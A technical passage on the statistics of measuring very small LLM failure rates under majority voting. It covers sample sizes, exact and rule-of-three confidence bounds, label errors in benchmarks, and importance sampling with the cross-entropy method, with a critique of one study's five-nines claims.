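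The success of this approach doesn't carry over to voting. For large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on problems whose success probability is near 0, and Kazdan and colleagues note that distinguishing a success probability of 0.25 from one of 0.75 adds little information. For majority voting with two possible answers, that difference determines whether the vote fails or succeeds as the number of votes grows. Their method also makes extra attempts at the problems that look hardest, whereas evaluating voting would require extra calls on inputs whose answers are divided.

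### Learning the whole distribution

Statisticians have studied the general problem since the 1960s, when Frederic Lord tried to infer the spread of ability among test-takers from short tests. In the modern version, N coins with unknown biases are each tossed t times, and the task is to estimate the distribution of the biases. An estimate's error is its earth mover's distance from the true distribution, which is the share of coins that would have to move multiplied by the distance they would move.

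Estimating each coin's bias by its observed frequency in t flips gives an error of order 1/√t, however many coins there are. Tian and colleagues instead estimate the first t moments of the distribution of biases and then search for a distribution that matches them. With enough coins, this reduces the error to order 1/t. They also prove that for any method and any number of coins, there is a population on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4t). They tested their method on records of 25,156 flights, using ten or fewer records per flight to estimate the distribution of late-departure probabilities. The estimate closely matched the distribution calculated from at least 50 records per flight.

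Matching moments stops working when t exceeds the order of log N (about 12 for 100,000 inputs), because the estimates of high moments become too noisy. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that choosing the distribution under which the observed counts are most probable avoids this problem. The error of this estimate is of order 1/t for small t and 1/√(t log N) over a range of larger t. They also note that many distributions can attain the same maximum likelihood. If a program returns only one of them, that distribution and any floor calculated from it may be arbitrary.

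These guarantees bound the average error over all inputs, so they constrain a rare tail very little. Moving the hard inputs of the invented population from e = 0.9 to e = 0.49 would eliminate the floor, but the earth mover's distance between the two populations is only 0.0005 × 0.41, or about 0.0002. An estimate that the model never makes a mistake would be off by only 0.0024, the single-call failure rate. With 16 calls per input, no method can guarantee an error of 1/64 (about 0.016) or less for all populations. The guarantee could not rule out a model that never fails until there were more than about 100 calls per input.

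The same error in the distribution also produces a larger error in the vote failure rate as K grows. The vote failure probability rises most steeply at e = 1/2, where its slope is about 3.1 for K = 15 and grows in proportion to √K. An earth mover's distance of 0.016 could therefore change μ_15 by up to about 5 percentage points, which is a hundred times the invented population's failure rate at that K.

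## How many inputs a small failure rate requires

Repeated calls show how a model behaves on the inputs an evaluator has drawn, but not on hard inputs that were never drawn. The number of inputs therefore limits how small a failure rate the evaluator can measure. Let μ be the vote failure rate at the chosen K, and suppose for now that each input gets one fresh vote of K calls.

### Counting failures

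An evaluator who draws N random inputs and sees X vote failures estimates μ as X/N. The variance of this estimate is μ(1 − μ)/N. Dividing its square root by μ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ)

Testing N inputs at a failure rate of μ produces Nμ failures on average. When μ is small, the relative precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator sees. A hundred failures give a relative standard error of 10%, and 10,000 give 1%. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, seeing a hundred failures takes about 10 million inputs.

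Kim and colleagues also arrive at 10 million inputs in their example. They count the K votes on each input as one inference, so the number of model calls is K times larger. With 16 votes per input, 10 million inputs require 160 million calls.

| Goal, for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ | Inputs | Calls at K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate with a 10% relative standard error | 10 million | 160 million |
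| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵, if no vote fails | 300,000 | 4.8 million |
| Tell 10⁻⁵ from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 80% power | 2.4 million per model | 38 million per model |

All three figures are inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a rate of 10⁻³ requires a hundredth as many inputs.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a margin of error of 10% of the failure rate requires about 384 failures, or 38 million inputs at a rate of 10⁻⁵. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin relative to the rate. It also checks a common textbook rule that the normal approximation is adequate with at least 5 expected failures. With 5 expected failures, the 95% margin is 88% of the rate.

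### Intervals when failures are few

The interval of two standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average is approximately normal when the sample is large. If no vote fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that the lower limit can also fall below zero. When the rate is small, this happens with one, two or three failures.

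A large N doesn't solve the problem, because the quality of the approximation depends on the expected number of failures. If that number is 1, there are no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains the true rate gives the coverage:

| Expected number of failures | Actual coverage of a "95%" normal interval |
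|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 93% |

At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the first row corresponds to 100,000 inputs.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. For a 95% interval after X failures, the upper limit is the rate at which X or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which X or more would occur 2.5% of the time. With a million inputs, the two methods give these limits, in failures per million:

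| Failures seen | Normal interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 81 to 122 |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, which is approximate but has average coverage closer to 95%, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. When no vote fails, the choice hardly matters because the upper limit is 3.7/N for the Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals and 3.8/N for the Wilson interval.

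### When no vote fails

If the failure rate is μ, all N votes succeed with probability (1 − μ)^N. The zero-failure bound is the rate at which this probability equals a chosen δ:

μ_max = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ)/N

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so after N successes and no failures, the failure rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). This limit is one-sided, while the 3.7/N in the table is larger because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% error on each side. Bounding the rate below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 inputs without a failure at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%.

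A system can meet the target and still be likely to fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of handling 300,000 inputs without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, about one-thirteenth of the target.

An evaluator who sees failures needs more inputs for the same bound. A 95% bound of 10⁻⁵ takes about 474,000 inputs with one failure and about 630,000 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies for simulated robots, suggests adding samples only when early results leave certification possible. The evaluator has to plan for any extension in advance. Suppose the evaluator accepts the system after 300,000 inputs with no failure, and otherwise extends the test to 474,000 inputs and accepts it if there has been only one failure in total. A system with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ would then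 pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A clean result also does little to distinguish between failure rates that are close together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. After 300,000 successes, a clean result is 4.5 times as probable at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁵. Reaching a ratio of 10 takes 460,000 successes. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the ratio between rates of 0.05% and 0.1% is only 1.3.

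### Comparing two models

To show that one model fails more often than another, the evaluator needs a difference in failure counts that stands out from chance. Suppose the true rates are μ_A and μ_B and each model gets its own N random inputs. The expected difference in counts is N(μ_B − μ_A), and its standard deviation is about √(N(μ_A + μ_B)). A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning that it detects the difference 80% of the time, when the expected difference is 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for N gives

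N = 7.85 · (μ_A + μ_B)/(μ_B − μ_A)²

Telling a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 2 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 2.4 million inputs per model, with about 24 and 47 expected failures. Telling 10⁻⁵ from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 165 million. Telling 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻³ takes only about 8,000, because the less reliable model fails about eight times and the other very likely doesn't fail at all.

Running both models on the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this paired design because models tend to find the same questions difficult. Inputs on which both models fail cancel out of the difference in failure rates. When failures are rare, pairing therefore replaces μ_A + μ_B in the formula with μ_A + μ_B − 2μ_AB, where μ_AB is the probability that both majority votes fail on a random input. If the worse model fails wherever the better one does, the number of inputs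 needed falls from 2.4 million to 785,000. If the worse model fails on only a tenth of the inputs where the better one fails, pairing reduces the number by about 7%.

### More inputs or more repeats

An evaluator with a fixed number of calls can run one vote on each of many inputs or several votes on fewer. Let D be the variance of v_K(x) between inputs and S the average of v_K(x)(1 − v_K(x)), the variance left by chance within an input. With R separate votes on each of N inputs, the variance of the estimate is

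(D + S/R)/N

The split between inputs and calls works as before, with a whole vote in place of a single call. If only the number of calls is limited, B calls allow N = B/(RK) inputs, and the variance becomes (K/B) · (RD + S). The variance rises with R, so one vote per fresh input is best.

Inputs with reliable answers can be expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats for single runs when each new problem has a cost. For votes, if a new input costs as much as c calls, their formula becomes

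R* = √(S·c/(D·K))

In the invented population, S/D is 0.92 at K = 4 and 0.0012 at K = 16. R* therefore exceeds 1 when an input costs more than about 4 calls at K = 4, or about 14,000 at K = 16. Since an evaluator cannot run part of a vote, a second vote is worthwhile only above twice those costs, about 9 and 27,000 calls. The threshold is much higher at K = 16 because nearly all the remaining failures come from hard inputs, where a second vote would almost always fail too.

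Templates generate inputs for almost nothing, so one vote per input is the right choice. Expert labels can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite 510 legal contracts whose labels cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. At one cent per call, 27,000 calls cost $270, so repeating a vote of 16 on each contract would be worthwhile.

The rule of one vote per input applies only to whole, separate votes. Averaging over subsets of a stored pool gives a more precise estimate than splitting the same calls into separate votes. If every input had e = 0.1, for example, 16 calls on each would estimate μ_8 more precisely than one vote of 8 on twice as many inputs. Sampling more inputs has no advantage in that case because they all have the same error rate. When hard inputs produce most of the failures, D dominates and new inputs are again more useful than extra calls on the same ones.

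Zhou and colleagues measured both variances for single runs. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, all five runs had the same result. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half the correct width for conclusions about new problems, and about twice the correct width for conclusions about the 99 problems. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because an evaluator cannot estimate S and D from single runs.

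A fixed set of inputs eventually runs out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) simulated this with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Only adding questions stopped helping once all 200 had been used, while a strategy that then moved on to different prompt wordings roughly halved the error.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) considers a fixed set of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If a model's five runs on each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. The paper's method therefore runs every task once, reruns a random 220 and uses the number of disagreements to calculate an interval for the score. On a coding benchmark, it gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 31%.

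These intervals are still too wide to confirm five nines of reliability, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. With 100,000 inputs, five planned votes each, and a second vote on 20,000 of them, the simplest interval that Cheng and colleagues give has a half-width of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ if no pair of votes disagrees. That is nine times the failure rate.

### Nowak's split and self-consistency error

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, recommends dividing the budget very differently. For B = mn calls, with m inputs and n calls on each, he finds that m and n should both be proportional to √B. His recommendation differs because he estimates the self-consistency error. For a yes-or-no question that a model answers "yes" with probability p, this error is min{p, 1 − p}, the probability that a response disagrees with the model's more probable answer.

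With one call per input, the observed frequency of "yes" is either 0 or 1, so the estimate of min{p, 1 − p} is always 0. Several calls are necessary to see any disagreement at all, and the estimate is too low on average for every finite n. Nowak bounds the expected squared error by

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from the choice of inputs, the second from the bias and the third from the randomness of the answers. Ignoring the small third term, the best choice is m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π). For a million calls, this means about 627 inputs with 1,596 calls each. The bound on the root-mean-square error is then 2 percentage points, which is 2,000 times a rate of 10⁻⁵. This bound is for the worst case, where inputs have p near 1/2, so the error for a reliable model could be much smaller.

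Self-consistency error cannot detect a consistent mistake because it is measured without the correct answers. In the invented population, the shaky inputs (e = 0.1) and the hard inputs (e = 0.9) both have a self-consistency error of 0.1, and an input that the model always gets wrong has a self-consistency error of 0. The population average is 0.199%, compared with a single-call failure rate of 0.239%, and it gives no information about the floor. An evaluator who followed this split to estimate μ_16 would also have too few inputs, since 627 random inputs contain no hard input 73% of the time.

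### What the five-nines bound can mean

For every model and template with no observed failure, Kim and colleagues report an interval from 0 to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. The upper end is ln(200)/1,000,000, the limit of a two-sided 99% confidence interval when a million votes produce no failures. This interval applies to Qwen on the tray template at K = 8 and 16, to gpt-oss on four templates and to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on five.

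Each template has far fewer possible inputs than there were draws. If a template has 100,000 equally likely inputs and the vote always fails on just one of them, μ is at least 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the bound. The tray template's printed parameter ranges give 108,000 inputs, each with a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁶, still well above the bound. For a template with 100,000 inputs, the bound is equivalent to claiming that the vote failure probabilities of all the inputs add up to less than 0.53.

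A million draws support that claim for votes resampled from the stored answers. Each input is drawn about ten times on average, so an input whose stored answers always lose the vote would almost certainly have come up. But the draws reuse the same stored answers, so repeating the vote on an input adds no evidence about how the model would do in a vote on newly generated answers.

Sixteen stored answers per input are enough for only one vote of 16 on each of 100,000 inputs. The probability that all of these votes succeed is the product of 1 − v_K(x) over the inputs, which is at most exp(−100,000 · μ). Setting this to 0.5% gives a bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the published one. A model whose vote fails 1% of the time on 530 inputs and never on the others would have that failure rate, and would have no failed votes about 0.5% of the time. Smaller votes allow a somewhat stronger bound. For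 example, gpt-oss has 40 stored answers per input, enough for five separate votes of 8. If none of those failed on any input, the bound would be about 10⁻⁵.

The number of inputs overstates the evidence for conclusions beyond the template. The sugar template has 101,250 versions but only 11,250 different calculations, because each calculation appears with nine combinations of name and drink. Names and drinks hardly affect failures, so the relevant sample size for generalizing to new ratios is the number of calculations. If we treat the 11,250 calculations as a random sample from a larger range of numbers and none of them fails, the same 99% convention gives a bound of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 90 times the published figure. Real users' questions differ from the template in more than their numbers, so testing more template inputs cannot bound the failure rate on those questions.

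### Wrong labels

An evaluator detects vote failures by comparing the voted answer with the label, which is the answer stored as correct. If the label is wrong and the voted answer is right, the evaluator records a false failure. Suppose 0.1% of labels are wrong and the model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁵. Ten million inputs would then produce about 100 real failures and 10,000 false ones, for a measured rate of about 0.101%. A model that never failed would have a measured rate of about 0.100%.

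If 0.1% of labels are wrong, a model with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁵ appears to fail on about 0.101% of inputs, and more inputs only make that estimate more precise. Subtracting the label error rate would require knowing it to within about 10⁻⁶. Label errors also make models harder to compare. With separate inputs for each model, distinguishing failure rates of 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 160 million inputs per model, instead of 2.4 million with correct labels. If both models answer the same inputs and are right where the labels are wrong, the false failures cancel in the comparison.

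Published benchmarks commonly have errors in well over 0.1% of their questions or answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave the questions of 15 benchmarks to several models and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Out of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. On average, 48% of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K were due to flaws in the benchmark, as were 77% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems.

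The cleaned sets are still small. By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score on the remaining 274 GSM8K questions could have a failure rate of up to 1.1%. Generating questions by program gives far more inputs and avoids many labelling mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues checked three program-generated logic benchmarks and found no bad questions in two of them and 9 out of 200 in the third. But a wrong formula or an ambiguous phrase in a template would recur in every question generated from it.

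Checking every apparent failure by hand removes the false failures, if the checkers are accurate. In the example above, they would have to examine 10,100 cases. If they mistook 1% of the label errors for model errors, 100 false failures would remain, as many as there are real ones. Vendrow and colleagues found one similar mistake when they compared their labels with an earlier expert correction of 100 of the same questions. An expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

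Checking failures by hand also misses every case in which the model gives the same wrong answer as the label, because these count as successes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) measures how often this happens when models choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models flagged 363 of 4,917 items as suspicious, and human experts changed the labels of 211. With the new labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5 that had matched the old labels.

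Those 5 items had counted as successes only because GPT-5.5's answer matched a wrong label, so a check of its failures would have missed them. They make up 0.1% of the benchmark, which is a hundred times a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The experts found them because other models disagreed with the label. The true number is probably higher, since the panel would not flag an item if all the models agreed with a wrong label. The share could be much lower on mathematics problems, because arithmetic is less open to dispute than word meanings.

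Even a small share of wrong labels matters when failures are this rare. If 0.1% of labels are wrong and the model's answer matches 2.4% of those wrong labels (5 in 211), the evaluator misses failures that occur at a rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Even after checking every apparent failure perfectly, the evaluator would report a rate of 10⁻⁵ when the true rate was 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

The share can rise further if a model's training data included the benchmark with its wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) advises checking for this when a model agrees unusually often with labels that stronger, independent models reject.

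To find hidden failures, the evaluator has to check successes too. By the rule of three, an evaluator using a random sample would have to check 300,000 successes by hand and find no hidden failures to bound the hidden failure rate below 10⁻⁵. Checking only the successes where another model or an independent program disagrees with the label takes much less work, but it misses any mistake that the second method shares.

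## Sampling the inputs that are likely to fail

Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a 10% relative standard error takes about 10 million random inputs, and the vote succeeds on nearly all of them. An evaluator who knows which inputs are likely to fail can sample those more often and reach the same precision with far fewer inputs in total. This oversampling would inflate the estimated failure rate, so the evaluator has to reweight the results to match the original distribution, a technique called *importance sampling*. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces its use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

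### The weighted estimate

Let Q be the distribution that the evaluator actually draws from, called the *proposal*. After one vote on each of N inputs, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ f_i · P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

where f_i is 1 if the vote on the i-th input fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio P/Q is the input's weight. If the proposal draws an input 50 times as often as P would, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

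The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels. The expected value of one term is

Σₓ Q(x) · v_K(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σₓ P(x) · v_K(x) = μ_K

This requires Q(x) to be above zero on every input that can fail. If the proposal never draws an input, the estimate omits that input's failures, however large the sample.

Suppose the vote failure rate is 0.05% and all the failures lie in a known 1% of inputs, so that 5% of the votes in that region fail. The evaluator draws half of the sample from the region and half from the original distribution. An input in the region then comes up 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 = 50.5 times as often as before, and its weight is 1/50.5, or 0.0198. The variance of one term is its average square minus the square of its average:

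0.0198 × 0.0005 − 0.0005² = 9.65 × 10⁻⁶

With uniform sampling, the variance is 0.0005 − 0.0005², or 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 52 times as large. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 3,900 inputs, instead of the 200,000 needed with uniform sampling. At K = 16, this reduces the number of model calls from 3.2 million to 62,000.

Drawing the whole sample from the region would double the saving, to about 105 times. But if the evaluator were wrong about the region, the sample would miss any failures outside it. Drawing half the sample from the original distribution protects against this.

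### The ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate for any proposal is

(1/N) · (Σₓ P(x)² · v_K(x)/Q(x) − μ_K²)

If the vote on each input either always fails or never fails, the best proposal is Q*(x) = P(x) · v_K(x)/μ_K. It draws only failing inputs, each with weight μ_K, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But the formula depends on μ_K, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, and on which inputs fail. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) notes the first difficulty and suggests looking for the closest available approximation to Q*.

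Kim and colleagues also aim for Q*, but it is no longer the best choice when the result of a vote on the same input can vary. The variance is lowest when Q is proportional to P(x) · √v_K(x), which gives more draws than Q* does to inputs that fail only occasionally. The variance under Q* can be much higher. Because every input in the invented population has at least a tiny chance of failing, Q* has exactly the same theoretical variance there as uniform sampling. At K = 4, for example, an easy input fails about six times in a million, but each such failure would have a weight of about 167. These failures account for nearly all of the theoretical variance, and a sample of practical size would almost certainly contain none of them.

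Hesterberg's remedy is the *defensive mixture*, which draws a share λ of the sample from the original distribution:

Q̃(x) = (1 − λ) · Q(x) + λ · P(x)

Since Q̃ is at least λ · P, no weight can exceed 1/λ. For a small failure rate, the variance is then at most about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, so with λ = 0.1 even a terrible proposal needs at most about ten times as many inputs. Hesterberg generally uses values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and larger ones for harder problems. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance, which is a risk without this bound.

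The choice of λ matters more when the proposal is estimated. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) studies this case for continuous distributions. One term of its bound divides the error in the learned proposal by λ, and another grows with λ, so λ should be larger when the proposal is poorly learned.

### Learning a proposal from failures

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal in rounds. In each round, it draws a sample, picks out the cases closest to the rare event, and shifts the proposal towards them. The tutorial by de Boer and colleagues estimates the probability that the shortest path through a small network with random edge lengths is longer than 2, which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Plain simulation took 100 million samples to reach a relative error of 3%, while the cross-entropy method took five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final 100,000.

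That example works so well because each path has a length, which lets the method learn from near misses. The first round may produce no path with a length close to 2, but the longest 10% still show which edges matter. The next round draws longer paths and uses a higher threshold, which reaches 2 by the fifth round. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues has no similar measure of how close a vote came to failing, since a vote either fails or succeeds.

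Their algorithm relies on the structure of the templates, whose parameters are independent and uniform under P. The proposal has the same form, with a separate probability distribution for each parameter, so the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its values. This is a *factorised* proposal. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with every value of every parameter equally likely.
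2. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, run a vote of K on each, and record the failures.
3. If no vote failed, keep the proposal and start the next round.
4. Otherwise, give each value a new probability equal to its weighted share of the failures, with weights P/Q for the current proposal.
5. Take 10% of this new distribution and 90% of the old one.
6. After ten rounds, mix the proposal with the original distribution, using λ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.
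7. Draw inputs from the mixture, calculate the weighted estimate μ̂ and the standard deviation σ̂ of its terms, and report μ̂ ± 2.576 · σ̂/√M as a 99% interval, where M is the number of inputs.

Step 4 comes from minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q* to the proposal, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A factorised proposal minimizes this divergence when each parameter has the same distribution as among the failures under P. The failures need weights because they are sampled from the proposal rather than from P. Suppose a round on the sugar template finds six failures in which the number for water is 1, a value that the proposal draws three times as often as P does, and one failure with another value drawn at its original frequency. The six count one-third each and the seventh counts fully, so the value 1 gets a probability of 2/3 instead of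 the unweighted 6/7.

Step 5, called smoothing, keeps a few failures from changing the proposal too much. If the only failure in the first round involved Sophie and coffee, step 4 alone would make every later input about Sophie and coffee. With smoothing, Sophie's probability rises only from 33% to 40%. Smoothing also ensures that every value still has at least 35% of its original probability after ten updates.

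### Measured gains

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on their three models and nine templates. They drew between 500 and 100,000 inputs per learning round and between 1,000 and a million for the estimate. They define efficiency gain as the number of inputs uniform sampling needs for a given interval width, divided by the number importance sampling needs. The table shows some of their results with λ = 0.1. K is 4, 8 or 16 for Qwen and Gemini, and 8, 16 or 24 for gpt-oss.

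| Model and template | Smallest K | Middle K | Largest K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0: remoras | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Qwen, 4: popcorn | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| Qwen, 5: sugar | 2.15 | 3.67 | 6.93 |
| Qwen, 6: fruit | 5.36 | 15.84 | 17.12 |
| gpt-oss, 0: remoras | 3.34 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| gpt-oss, 7: juggling | 2.89 | 2.80 | 4.45 |
| Gemini, 0: remoras | 0.96 | 4.05 | 5.29 |
| Gemini, 4: popcorn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
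| Gemini, 6: fruit | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |

At this λ, the gain is above 2 in 34 of the 52 combinations and above 10 in six. The median is about 2.8, far below the largest gain of 156. When failures are spread across many inputs, as on Gemini's popcorn template, the method neither helps nor does much harm. Most gains change little with λ, but the largest falls from 156 to 85 at λ = 0.3 and 83 at λ = 0.5.

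The 156-fold gain comes from failures on a single multiplication. The fruit template gives the size of a farmer's field and the number of fruits per unit of area. At the largest K, Gemini's concentration scores on these two parameters are 0.983 and 0.889, the highest possible for parameters with 60 and 9 values. Essentially every failure therefore had the same pair of numbers, and Kim and colleagues give 35 × 43 as their example. Only 150 of the template's 81,000 inputs contain that pair, and the vote fails on them about half the time.

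After ten smoothed updates towards this pair, the proposal would draw it 45% of the time instead of 0.19%. With λ = 0.1, the variance formula gives a gain of about 280 for inputs drawn from the final proposal. The measured gain is probably lower because some of the inputs came from earlier rounds, when the proposal was less concentrated.

### Why the gains grow with K

Failures spread evenly over all inputs limit the gain, because no proposal can find them faster than uniform sampling. If a share s of the failures is spread this way, even a perfect proposal can reduce the number of inputs needed by at most a factor of about 1/s, or about fivefold when s is one fifth.

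Larger votes remove these scattered failures and leave the ones on hard inputs. The table below shows how much this affects the possible gain in the invented population. The middle column uses the best possible proposal, with probabilities proportional to P · √v_K. The last column uses Q* with a defensive share of 10%, which is closer to what the algorithm aims for.

| Votes K | Best possible gain | Gain with Q* and λ = 0.1 |
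|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 |
| 8 | 500 | 96 |
| 16 | 6,300 | 179 |

These figures assume that the proposal separates easy, shaky and hard inputs perfectly. On the real templates, the parameter values separate them only partly, and the measured gains are much smaller. The single-call row agrees with Kim and colleagues' caveat that the method may be less effective without voting because the failures are less consistent.

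A proposal that suits one K can be a poor choice for another. Using the K = 16 proposal from the last column to estimate the single-call failure rate would give about six times the variance of uniform sampling. In a more extreme example from Hesterberg, which uses a normal distribution, a proposal that cut the variance for a 1% tail probability by a factor of 37 raised the variance for the mean by a factor of 1,433. An evaluator who wants the failure rate at several values of K should learn a proposal for each or use a larger λ.

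### Before the first failure

Until a vote fails, the proposal stays uniform and the method is plain random sampling. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the first failure takes 100,000 inputs on average, or 1.6 million model calls at K = 16. A learning phase with ten rounds of 10,000 inputs would have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

This is a known weakness of the cross-entropy method. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the rarity of failures a major challenge for it. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) states that the method's starting distribution has to produce at least a few of the rare events.

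The search for the first failure also limits the saving. Uniform sampling needs 1/(r²μ) inputs for a relative standard error of r, and finding one failure takes about 1/μ inputs. The saving is therefore at most a factor of about 1/r², which is 100 for a 10% error and 10,000 for a 1% error. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the saving can still be large if the evaluator can run the roughly 100,000 inputs needed to find the first failure.

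Importance sampling does not reduce the number of inputs needed to show only that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵. If no vote fails, all the inputs come from the original distribution, and the rule of three still requires 300,000 of them. The lowest rate that Kim and colleagues measured with importance sampling is 0.017%, for gpt-oss on the remora template at K = 24. That is 17 times 10⁻⁵, so the study does not test the method at the five-nines reliability in its title.

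Learning the proposal from smaller votes can find failures sooner. On the remora template, Qwen fails 2.4 times as often at K = 4 as at K = 16, and each vote needs a quarter as many calls. The weighted estimate at K = 16 remains unbiased whatever votes the proposal was learned from, but some small-vote failures may be incidental and pull the proposal towards inputs that a vote of 16 gets right. The number of wrong answers in each vote could also serve as a graded score, like the path length in the tutorial.

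### Parameters that interact

A factorised proposal samples each parameter independently, but multiplication errors depend on the pair of numbers. This caused no problem on Gemini's fruit template because there was only one bad pair. With two bad pairs that share no number, say 35 × 43 and 25 × 37, the proposal would raise the probability of all four numbers. Half of the draws that combine these numbers would then be 35 × 37 or 25 × 43, which the model gets right.

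The waste grows with the number of pairs. In the worst case, the proposal does not improve however many failures the method observes. Suppose two parameters have ten values each and the vote fails exactly when the two values are equal. Then 10% of the inputs fail, but each value of each parameter appears in a tenth of the failures, just as it does under P. The proposal therefore stays uniform, and the gain is 1 instead of 10 or more.

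Kim and colleagues describe the independence assumption as a tractable approximation. Outside language models, *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) also describes the cross-entropy method as efficient if the family of proposals is suitable. An evaluator who suspects that the two numbers interact could treat them as a single parameter. For the fruit template, that parameter would have 540 values, instead of 9 for one number and 60 for the other, so learning the probabilities would take more failures.

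Another option is a mixture of several factorised proposals, one for each group of failures. Mixtures are common in engineering, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when the failures form several separate groups. The concentration scores can mislead here because each is computed for one parameter at a time, and they would be zero in the example with equal values.

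A poor proposal makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The interval may be misleading, however.

### Failures outside the learned region

The interval in step 7 depends on the variation among the failures in the sample. If the region in the earlier example still contains 1% of the inputs but only nine-tenths of the failures, the failure rate is still 0.05%, with 0.045% from the region and 0.005% from elsewhere. An evaluator who has learned the region draws 90,000 inputs from it and 10,000 from the original distribution.

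On average, the sample contains 0.5 failures from outside the region, and with probability 61% it contains none. In that case, the estimate is close to 0.045%, with a 99% interval of about ±0.0018%, which excludes the true rate. If one outside failure appears, it has a weight of 10, raises the estimate by 0.01 percentage points and widens the interval enough to include the true rate. A nominal 99% interval would therefore miss the true rate about 61% of the time, and the evaluator would see nothing unusual in the sample. With λ = 0.5, this would happen about 8% of the time.

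With λ = 0.1, about 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs came from the original distribution. If none of them revealed a failure outside the region, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of such failures below 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This limit is about 17 times the half-width of the interval. Importance sampling precisely measures the failures it has found, but only the draws from the original distribution can limit the rate of those it hasn't found. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 draws from the original distribution, the same number as before.

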